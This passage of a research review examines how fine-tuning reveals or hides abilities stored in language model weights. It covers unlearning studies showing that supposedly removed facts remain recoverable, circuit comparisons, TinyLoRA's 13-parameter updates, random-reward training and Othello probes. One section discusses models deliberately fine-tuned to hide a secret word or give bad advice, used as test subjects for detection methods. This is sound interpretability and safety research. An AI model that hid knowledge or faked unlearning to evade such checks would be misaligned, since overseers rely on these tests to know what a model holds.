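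Models that had rarely counted b's before took the shortcut. They did well on new strings that followed the same pattern and badly on strings that didn't. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. If f(x) is the number of a's in a string x, the fine-tuned model computes

g(f(x)), with g(n) = n + 1.

For "aabbb" this gives 3, which is correct. For "abbbb" it gives 2, although there are four b's.

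If the wrapper account is right, such a model still counts a's internally and then changes the result, so that its output makes the ability look lost. To test this, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Choosing which neurons to remove adds some information, but probably far too little to build a counting procedure that the model didn't already have.

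Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's from the hidden states in most settings. A probe on a model that had never counted a's would have been a useful control. In the compiled models, attention gave evidence that did not depend on a trained probe. It went entirely to the a's before fine-tuning and stayed there afterwards unless the learning rate was larger and the shortcut was unavailable.

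### How fast is fast?

In *reverse fine-tuning*, researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model on a new task and then fine-tune it again on the original task. Jain and colleagues compared such models with one that had learned in pre-training to count b's but not a's. That model is a good control because it already knew the format and how to count.

The control needed about 4,500 steps to count a's perfectly, and did so only with the larger of two learning rates. Models that had counted both letters fairly often in pre-training recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, even with the smaller learning rate. Models that had rarely counted b's, which had the clearest wrappers, took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the control, even though removing a few neurons could restore the ability in similar models. So relearning speed can greatly understate how much of an ability is left.

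Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to include features such as plot twists on request, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. They used three methods, the simplest of which only filtered the fine-tuning data. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist as they retrained the models to write twists, using the larger learning rate.

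| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and "mix & match" | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Filtering alone left many twists in place, so the quick recovery that followed proves little. The second row is the fairest comparison with the control, since both models start at 12%. The fine-tuned model was ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so a test at that point alone would have found no sign of an earlier ability.

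These percentages are also very rough. All but one are multiples of one sixteenth, rounded to the nearest point, so each may come from only 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five. The overall result is more convincing than that single comparison because all six combinations of method and learning rate scored higher than the control at both 30 and 300 steps. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models also reached a loss that the controls never reached.

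### Facts that retraining cannot teach

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) study *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular facts. They point out that the number of training steps a model takes to recover a fact can't show whether the fact was still in its weights without a copy of the model that never saw the fact for comparison. Such a copy of a large model is expensive to produce, so they instead retrained the model on data from which it could not learn the facts they tested.

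They define successful removal using mutual information. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that year instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

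To test this, Deeb and Roger randomly divide the unlearned facts into a training set T and a test set V. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V. If unlearning only stopped the model from giving answers of this kind, training on T may also restore its accuracy on V. If the facts in V are gone, training on T shouldn't raise that accuracy.

This works only if the facts are independent. If the dataset listed the years when successive kings took the throne, four of the dates would narrow down the fifth, and the model could work out V from T. Deeb and Roger therefore used facts such as the years of unrelated events. They cut another set of questions from 3,260 to 785, mainly to remove pairs that might cover the same fact. They also made a dataset of random names with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

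They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights.

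The questions have four options, so guessing inflates this figure a little. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, which is a recovery rate of 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores lowers the rate to 83%. Without this correction, a model that answered at random would have a recovery rate of 31%.

The shared format of T and V is a smaller problem than it may seem. Deeb and Roger used ordinary sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, and multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it. Retraining can restore a model's ability to answer such questions, but that ability isn't enough to work out whether Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978. The model might, however, learn something from retraining about which options tend to be right. Giving the retrained model the options without the question could measure this.

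For the random birthdays, Deeb and Roger did have a model that had never known the facts. After retraining on T, its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. Chance is 25%, and picking the best of many training settings on so few questions would be expected to add a few points. Two of the unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35% on this dataset, so their accuracy was also below 35%, close to that of the model that had never known the facts. The third method had a high recovery rate.

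The same unlearning method could leave facts from pre-training recoverable but make facts from fine-tuning very hard to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, though they have only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, researchers who teach a model invented facts and then test whether unlearning removes them will overestimate how well it works.

A failure to recover the facts doesn't prove that they are gone, because the model might hide each one separately. Deeb and Roger tested a version of this case. They taught the birthdays to the lower half of the model's layers, froze those layers, and then trained only the upper half to unlearn some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect facts that are known to be present, even when the model hides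 some and not others.

The test is also sensitive to small flaws in the data. An early version of the birthday dataset accidentally listed a few names twice, with different birth years, and with that version, retraining did recover the facts after unlearning. The result changed when Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, but they don't explain how so few had such a large effect.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after unlearning. Unrelated data can't supply the missing answers, so using it is a simple way to keep the training data independent of the test. They also found that adding worked examples to the prompt or simply rewording the question could raise accuracy more than tenfold, so some of the knowledge was accessible without retraining.

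### The same heads before and after fine-tuning

These experiments infer what is in a model's weights from how it behaves after more training. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) directly compared a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. They used a task called *entity tracking*, keeping track of the things a text mentions. A prompt might list the contents of seven boxes, beginning "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". The right answer is "apple", and picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

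The base model, Llama-7B, scored 66%. Developers had fine-tuned it on arithmetic to make Goat-7B, using an adapter, and FLoat-7B, by updating the model's own weights. Both fine-tuned models scored 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the box task. Prakash and colleagues wanted to know whether arithmetic training had given these models a new way to do the task or improved the old one.

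They first looked for the base model's *circuit*, a set of components that together carry out the task. They used *path patching*, which replaces what one component passes to another with its value from a different prompt. They scored each path by

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original,

where p is the probability of the right answer. Paths with the most negative scores matter most. After discarding heads that contributed little, they had 72 attention heads. They then replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured accuracy in each model. The same 72 heads, chosen using only the base model, gave these results:

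| Model | Whole model (%) | 72 heads (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, the base model | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 67 | 65 | 0 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 1 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 1 |

The random sets are a weak baseline, because a model that keeps so few randomly chosen heads can hardly do anything. But when Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat for circuits from scratch, they found about the same heads and roughly a hundred more. Fine-tuning had apparently kept the original circuit and added to it.

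The heads also did the same work in the fine-tuned models as in the base model. In the base model, some heads pass on the position of the right object in the list, and others use that position to fetch the object. Copying the output of the position heads from a prompt that asks about the third box into one that asks about the first box makes the model name the third object in the second prompt's list. The same heads had this effect in the fine-tuned models.

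To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced *cross-model activation patching*. They ran the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy considerably.

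Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fetching step improved most, but this doesn't quite follow, because fetching is the last step in the circuit. By then, the fine-tuned model has usually found the right object, so the patch may simply copy its answer into the base model. The gain from patching the position heads is better evidence of where the improvement arose. The base model could use the fine-tuned model's hidden states, which suggests that fine-tuning didn't change how the model encodes objects and positions. If it had, the patches would probably have made the base model worse.

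### When the circuit has to change

Llama-7B could already do the task fairly well, so it had a circuit to improve. Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) obtained a similar result in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* for another task that GPT-2 Small already did well, completing sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". Up to 100 passes through the training data strengthened the existing heads, even those that work against the right answer, and other heads began to do the same jobs.

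Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on wrong answers, such as "Stephanie" instead of "Rebecca", and the heads that normally copy the right name stopped doing so. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original mechanism returned after very few passes through the data. This experiment resembles reverse fine-tuning, but it provides evidence about the mechanism as well as the score. It doesn't show that those heads had kept their function in a hidden form, because the rest of the network might make them the easiest place to rebuild it. Resetting the heads to random weights before retraining would help to distinguish these explanations.

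Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that the base models did badly. The components in the circuits stayed largely the same during fine-tuning, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Some of that difference may come from how the changes were counted, because a component can stay in a circuit even when most of its connections change. Still, the result suggests that a list of important heads is not enough to show that a mechanism has survived.

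*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that mechanisms found in a model's current weights are a fundamentally inadequate guide to its later states. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested a practical version of this claim on Mistral-7B by fine-tuning only the 20% of weights that seemed most important for a task and comparing several ways of choosing them.

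Fine-tuning a random fifth of the weights gave 43.8% accuracy on arithmetic, and fine-tuning the fifth that looked most important beforehand gave 55.8%. Choosing the fifth after a brief trial run of fine-tuning on 1% of the data gave 87.2%. On logic problems, the weights chosen before fine-tuning did no better than random ones (87.5% against 88.3%). So examining the model before it was trained on a task revealed little about which weights would be useful to fine-tune. The size of the differences is less reliable, because fine-tuning all the weights gave only 15.7% on arithmetic, which suggests that the training settings suited some methods much better than others.

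Given these results, how much we can infer about the original model from a fine-tuned one depends on how well the original did the task. If it did the task well, finding the same circuit after fine-tuning is good evidence about how it worked. If it failed, the circuit in the fine-tuned model may be largely new. The inference is therefore weakest for tasks the original model struggles with, which are the tasks for which Prakash and colleagues suggest that studying a fine-tuned model could be especially useful.

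### Training leaves its own marks

Fine-tuning can also add structure that has little to do with the ability a researcher wants to study. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Some were trained on false facts about a single subject, such as how to bake a cake, and others were trained to give bad advice in one field, to hide a secret word or to express a love of cats.

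They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' hidden states in the middle layer:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning).

When researchers translated this average difference into words, 20 to 80% of the top words at the most revealing position were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary". This suggests that fine-tuning affected more than texts about cakes, since otherwise the average should be close to meaningless. Adding the difference to the model's hidden states also made it write about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

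Minder and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With these results and up to five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. Other language models graded the answers, which adds some noise, but changing the graders made little difference.

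The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "this is about cakes" all the time, whatever the text. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the mark had been making them worse. In the third, a Gemma model, they got slightly worse, but similar replacements along unrelated directions also made them worse.

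Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the mark. Even one ordinary document for every ten on the special subject made a large difference, and with equal numbers of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the mixture also made it harder for some models to learn the false facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of ordinary text removed the mark, but the model also learned the false facts clearly less well.

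These findings matter because researchers often test their methods on models fine-tuned to have a known secret or bad habit, using them as stand-ins for ordinary models. A method that finds the secret or habit may only be detecting traces of the narrow training, which an ordinary model with the same property might not have. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after training of intermediate breadth, and few or none after the broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

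The same problem could affect the earlier test of activation oracles, in which the oracles recovered facts that models had learned in fine-tuning. Recovering a fact learned among billions of others in pre-training might have been much harder. Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays show that facts from fine-tuning can also be easier to remove, so using them as stand-ins for facts from pre-training can mislead in tests of both recovery and removal.

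Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while still teaching the model what it is supposed to learn. Researchers who already have a narrowly trained model could remove the average difference δ from its hidden states and run their method again. If the method stops working but the model still has the secret or habit, the method was probably relying on the mark.

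## What an update of 13 parameters can show

Deeb and Roger chose their retraining data so that it could not teach a model the facts they tested. Another way to limit what training can teach is to leave almost no room to store it. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) added 13 trained numbers to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights. Each number takes 16 bits, so the update fits in 26 bytes. With it, the model solved 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

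### Shrinking an adapter

The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA, changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin trained matrices, W′ = W + AB. Even the thinnest version adds about 3 million numbers to a model with 8 billion weights, because A and B together have one entry for each row and column of W, and the model has hundreds of matrices like W.

Morris and colleagues' method, *TinyLoRA*, takes nearly everything in the adapter from the original weights or from a random number generator:

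W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and describe the two directions in which W acts most strongly. Vᵀ reduces the input to two numbers that measure how far it lies along those directions. Each P, a two-by-two grid of random numbers fixed before training, mixes those two numbers. UΣ then turns the result into a full-sized output. Training adjusts only the v's, which control how much of each mixture the adapter adds.

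Matrices can also share a trained number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, 196 in total, so 13 numbers can cover them all if up to 16 matrices share each one.

Morris and colleagues trained the 13 parameters by *reinforcement learning*. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a program gave each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if wrong. Training then made the model more likely to write the solutions that scored above the average of the four.

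### How much the update added

In the main experiment, the model scored 76% on GSM8K before training and 91% after training 13 parameters. Training 120 parameters raised the score to 95%, and training just one added about 4 points. But in a second experiment, with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues give the score before training as 88.2%, a figure they took from another study. The model with 13 trained parameters scored 91.8% in that experiment, a gain of only 3.6 points. The two studies may have worded the prompts or checked the answers differently. With either starting score, the model had most of its 91% accuracy before these parameters were trained, and it had already been through instruction training.

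The gains on harder tests were larger. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.6%. Averaged over six tests, it rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% with all the weights trained. Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full training, though the 40.3% and 55.2% averages also come from the other study.

### Why supervised training needed more

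Morris and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to predict written solutions word by word. The model reached only 83% on GSM8K when they trained 13 parameters, and 84% when they trained 120. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

They suggest this is because a written solution contains a lot of information that doesn't affect whether it is correct. One solution may begin "First, we add" and another "Adding these gives", and the supervised model is penalised for failing to predict either. A tiny adapter has no room for such details. In reinforcement learning, each solution provides at most one bit of feedback. With 7,500 problems, four solutions each and three passes through the data, the total is at most 90,000 bits. Features of the text that don't affect correctness should also cancel out over many solutions,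 because they aren't correlated with reward.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the model trained on its own text in reinforcement learning and on somebody else's in supervised training. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would help separate the effect of the text from that of the reward.

### Counting the bits

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 13 × 16 = 208 bits. An answer between 0 and 999 takes about 10 bits, so the update could store at most about 20 such answers, even if the model needed no extra information to match them to the questions.

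Training could do slightly better by luck, because it doesn't matter which questions the model gets right. Take an invented test of 1,000 questions with answers from 0 to 999, and suppose that each of the 2²⁰⁸ possible updates makes a useless model guess at random in a different way. The expected number of updates with at least 48 right answers is

2²⁰⁸ × P(at least 48 right out of 1,000) ≈ 4,

and for 49 right answers it is below 0.1. So the best of all possible updates would probably score about 4.8%. A model that scores 91% must owe nearly all of its success to something other than the update. The same applies to the gain alone. Fifteen points on this test would be 150 more right answers, or about 1,500 bits if the update had to store them.

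The test questions were not among the training problems, so it is unlikely that training simply stored their answers. Having only 13 parameters also limits how much the update can contain about regularities that training and test problems share. OptiPrompt, which could exploit such regularities, trained about 300 times as many parameters for each relation. Still, the update's 208 bits are probably enough to hold a short instruction in compressed English, such as "work through the problem step by step".

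### What the count leaves out

The 208 bits do not include the prompt, whose wording can also help the model. They also leave out the random matrices, the decomposition of the weights and the code that applies the adapter, but these omissions are less serious. A short program can regenerate the random matrices, which were not trained on mathematics, and the decomposition depends only on the base model. Morris and colleagues did choose the best of seven learning rates for each size of update, but that choice adds less than 3 bits.

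The count also leaves out the problems and computation needed to find the 13 numbers, so it is appropriate for claims about how much the update contains, but not about how easily someone could have found it.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show where the ability is or what it consists of. The 13 numbers changed matrices throughout the model, so they don't point to a particular component. A four-digit code has about 13 bits and may open a safe full of books. The books aren't in the code, but we can't learn their subject from its length. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their result doesn't show whether the model has a general ability to reason.

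The count also doesn't show what kind of change training made. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) similarly propose in *Tina* that larger adapters on a model with 1.5 billion parameters quickly learn the format of reasoning that the reward favours and leave the model's knowledge mostly unchanged. The scores can't confirm either hypothesis.

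### Better answers or steadier ones?

A replication by Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), *How Low Can You Go*, gives some evidence about the kind of change. They trained TinyLoRA adapters on ten models from four families and measured accuracy with both sampling and greedy decoding. *Sampling* picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while *greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. The table gives accuracy in percent for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning.

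| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 86.7 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 77.6 | 88.5 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

On GSM8K, nearly all the improvement disappears under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Training mostly made the model more reliable at sampling answers it already gave under greedy decoding. The untrained model with greedy decoding scored about 10 points higher than the trained model with sampling. On MATH-500, an update of 16 parameters also brought some improvement under greedy decoding, so steadier sampling may not fully explain the gains on harder problems.

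Results for other families were much weaker. Reinforcement learning with up to four trained numbers improved Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. That doesn't show that these models lack the ability, because training gave them little to learn from. They solved only 1 to 3% of the training problems, and in at least 90% of cases all four solutions to a problem received the same reward, which provides no learning signal. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a search method that doesn't rely on comparing solutions to the same problem. It did no better on these models, but it also gets little information when almost every answer is wrong. Morris and colleagues had more success with instruction-trained Llama models, which needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen and reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500.

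The replication by Kulkarni and colleagues did not clearly reproduce the original gain either. They could not distinguish the gains on instruction-trained Qwen models from noise. Even an ordinary adapter improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 2.9 points on MATH-500. But they trained on different problems and stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed 4,096 in the GSM8K experiment. If the original gain came partly from longer answers, the lower limit could have prevented it.

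### Task complexity

The counting argument has a general form. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the *complexity* of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can also use a model with weights θ, the shortest length is C(T_δ | θ). The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

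I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program that solves 90% of a set of school problems is 10 million bits long, and that the shortest one with access to a model is 5,000 bits long. The model then holds 9,995,000 bits of information about the task at that level of performance.

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Researchers can only find upper bounds, by writing programs and testing them. If a program of 5,000 bits scores 90%, then C(T₉₀ | θ) is at most 5,000, but a shorter program may do as well. C(T_δ) is even harder to estimate, because estimating it requires a good short program that works without any pre-trained model. Subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the true difference in either direction, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not report values of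 I.

The definition also puts no limit on how the program uses the weights. If a model contained an encrypted list of answers and the program contained a short key, the model would hold plenty of information about the task, even though no ordinary prompt would bring it out. So a short program is good evidence of information in the weights, but it is good evidence of a latent ability only if it is an ordinary kind of program, such as a prompt.

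### One scale for prompts, data and adapters

Measuring different interventions in bits makes them comparable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress prompts and fine-tuning examples using the model's probabilities, much as Voita and Titov's online code compresses labels. An adapter usually takes 16 bits per trained number. In each case they add the length of the Python script, but not of the libraries it uses.

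They applied this to three pre-trained models, which scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of the shortest successful programs were prompts. The script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits, so if this program was a prompt, the compressed text took about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised OLMo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

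Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small sets of fine-tuning examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. This order is partly due to the researchers trying only adapters with far more than 13 parameters. But TinyLoRA might not be especially short on this scale, because the script for an ordinary adapter takes 8,376 bits, about 40 times as many as the 13 parameters.

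An update that seems small can also turn out to be large on the common scale. Some researchers have compressed the change that fine-tuning makes to a model to about one bit per weight and taken this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, one bit per weight would be about 3 billion bits. The whole GSM8K training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes about 30 million bits, so a description that included the data and repeated the fine-tuning would be about a hundred times shorter.

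### Random, pre-trained and post-trained models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same methods on models at three stages: with random weights (the control), after pre-training, and after *post-training*, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and solve problems. For OLMo3-7B, the best score on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training.

Some of the programs were large enough to hold a full set of weights, though, so one could have contained the entire pre-trained model. The 1.1% score therefore shows only that training on the available examples didn't find such weights, not that programs can't do better with a random model.

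After post-training, much shorter programs could also reach high scores. The pre-trained OLMo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and the pre-trained SmolLM3 needed one of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of its weights. In the post-trained models, accuracy barely changed beyond 10,000 bits. Some of this effect may be specific to GSM8K, because both models' post-training included material from its training set. Post-training may then have added the information instead of making existing information easier to use.

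### Is fine-tuning superficial?

Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* after turning a pre-trained model into a good assistant with 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. The 13-parameter result seems to support this.

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. If the ability were already there, they argued, a few examples should be enough for the best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that the hypothesis must specify a level of performance. A short program may reach 72%, while the last few points require far more information. OLMo3-32B fits this pattern. It reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes,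 and much larger programs hardly improved on that.

The reply makes the disagreement clearer but concedes much of the objection. The hypothesis is now that many complex tasks have "relatively small" programs with "relatively high" performance, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled threshold for either. This version is compatible with a great deal of learning after pre-training. The original claim that later training mostly teaches format is stronger, and program length can't establish it because it doesn't show whether a program changes format or ability.

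Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only a model's final layer and found that this was not enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they concluded that learning to reason isn't superficial. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training the final layer produced programs that were long and inaccurate. The failure of final-layer training is therefore weak evidence that no small change would work.

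### Answers that the model may have seen

The base model might contain the answers to GSM8K, although the 13 numbers can't. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of the model in the 13-number experiment, reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems in training.

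The counting argument still holds despite such contamination, because leaked answers would be in the base model and not in the update. But a small update might help the model either to reason or to recall solutions it has memorised, and the argument doesn't distinguish between the two. Morris and colleagues mention possible exposure to similar examples as a reason why Qwen needs so few trained numbers. Problems written after the model's training would be a much better test of whether the update helps it to reason.

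### Learning from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improved even when the rewards were unrelated to whether an answer was right. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Training with random rewards is equivalent to training a probe on random labels. If random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones, researchers can't credit most of the improvement to what the model learned from feedback. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

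*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination. It reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and found that just putting a question into Qwen's official chat format made the base models much less accurate. Training may therefore partly fix a format mismatch, which would make the starting score misleadingly low. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test.

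Other researchers think that the training algorithm favours answers that the model already gives a high probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how evenly the model spreads its probability, and that the training problems used in its experiments don't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. The second point is weak evidence against contamination, because a model can be trained on problems from unlisted sources.

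*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on artificially generated arithmetic problems using checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain these gains fully. Two checkpoints started at 3.5% accuracy, but with correct rewards one reached at most 8.5% and the other 55%. Neither correct nor random rewards helped checkpoints from early in pre-training much, but correct rewards helped later ones. Random rewards produced large gains only after the start of *mid-training*, a stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data.

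To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the quality of its answers, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. With solutions written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 4.5. In the best run, the later model rose from 13.5% to 80%. That run is informative here, although reporting the best run is usually bad practice. The random rewards contained nothing about the right answers, and choosing one run out of 16 by its test score supplies at most 4 bits, so almost all of the information behind the 80% must have come from elsewhere, mainly the model and the text of the prompts and solutions.

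Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, random-reward training raised a mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The model can't have learned arithmetic from this training, because the prompts contained no actual problems. A likely explanation is that some runs made it more consistent at writing out its reasoning and giving an answer in the requested form, which would let it use arithmetic it had already learned.

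## Othello boards and planetary orbits, where probing and fine-tuning disagree

In a board game, the position on the board and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal, whereas nobody can say exactly what a model must represent to solve school mathematics problems. Researchers have therefore trained small models on records of games and tested whether the models keep track of the board. Probes and edits to hidden states gave strong evidence that one model trained on Othello games tracks the board and uses that information. But a later fine-tuning test suggested that a similar model makes little use of the board when it learns something new.

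### A model trained only on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, but they can change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move is a single token that names a square, such as F4. There are 60 tokens, because the four centre squares are already filled at the start. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, so the model could learn which moves are legal but not which are good. The data did not include the rules, the colours of the discs or which squares are next to each other.

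On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues also trained a model on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That model chose illegal moves 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain its success.

### Reading the board from hidden states

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white after a given list of moves. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. At the best layer, a linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time on the trained model, only slightly better than the 26.7% on a randomly initialised one. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained model, but still about 25% on the random one. So the nonlinear probe couldn't accurately work out the board from the information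 about the moves that a random network preserves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe also works if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. On the same model, this probe was 99.6% accurate at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe with the labels black, white and empty.

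This fits the rules, since whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Suppose one direction in the hidden states represents "mine" for a certain square, and the square holds a black disc that nobody flips. The disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every move, which it can't do. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the color by combining the direction with whose turn it is. So the linear probe originally failed because of the labels the researchers chose, even though the information was in a simple form.

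Nanda and colleagues' own random-network baseline is hard to interpret. Its accuracy was at most 37%, well below the 53% that a probe would get by always answering "empty". A better comparison comes from Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, who places each probe's score between a floor, which simple facts about the input already allow, and a ceiling, which the full input allows:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

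For Othello, Garg calculated a floor from where the players had placed their discs. The linear probe for black and white scored below this floor. The probe for "mine" and "yours" covered 92% of the distance from floor to ceiling, so the hidden states contained most of what could be learned beyond disc placement.

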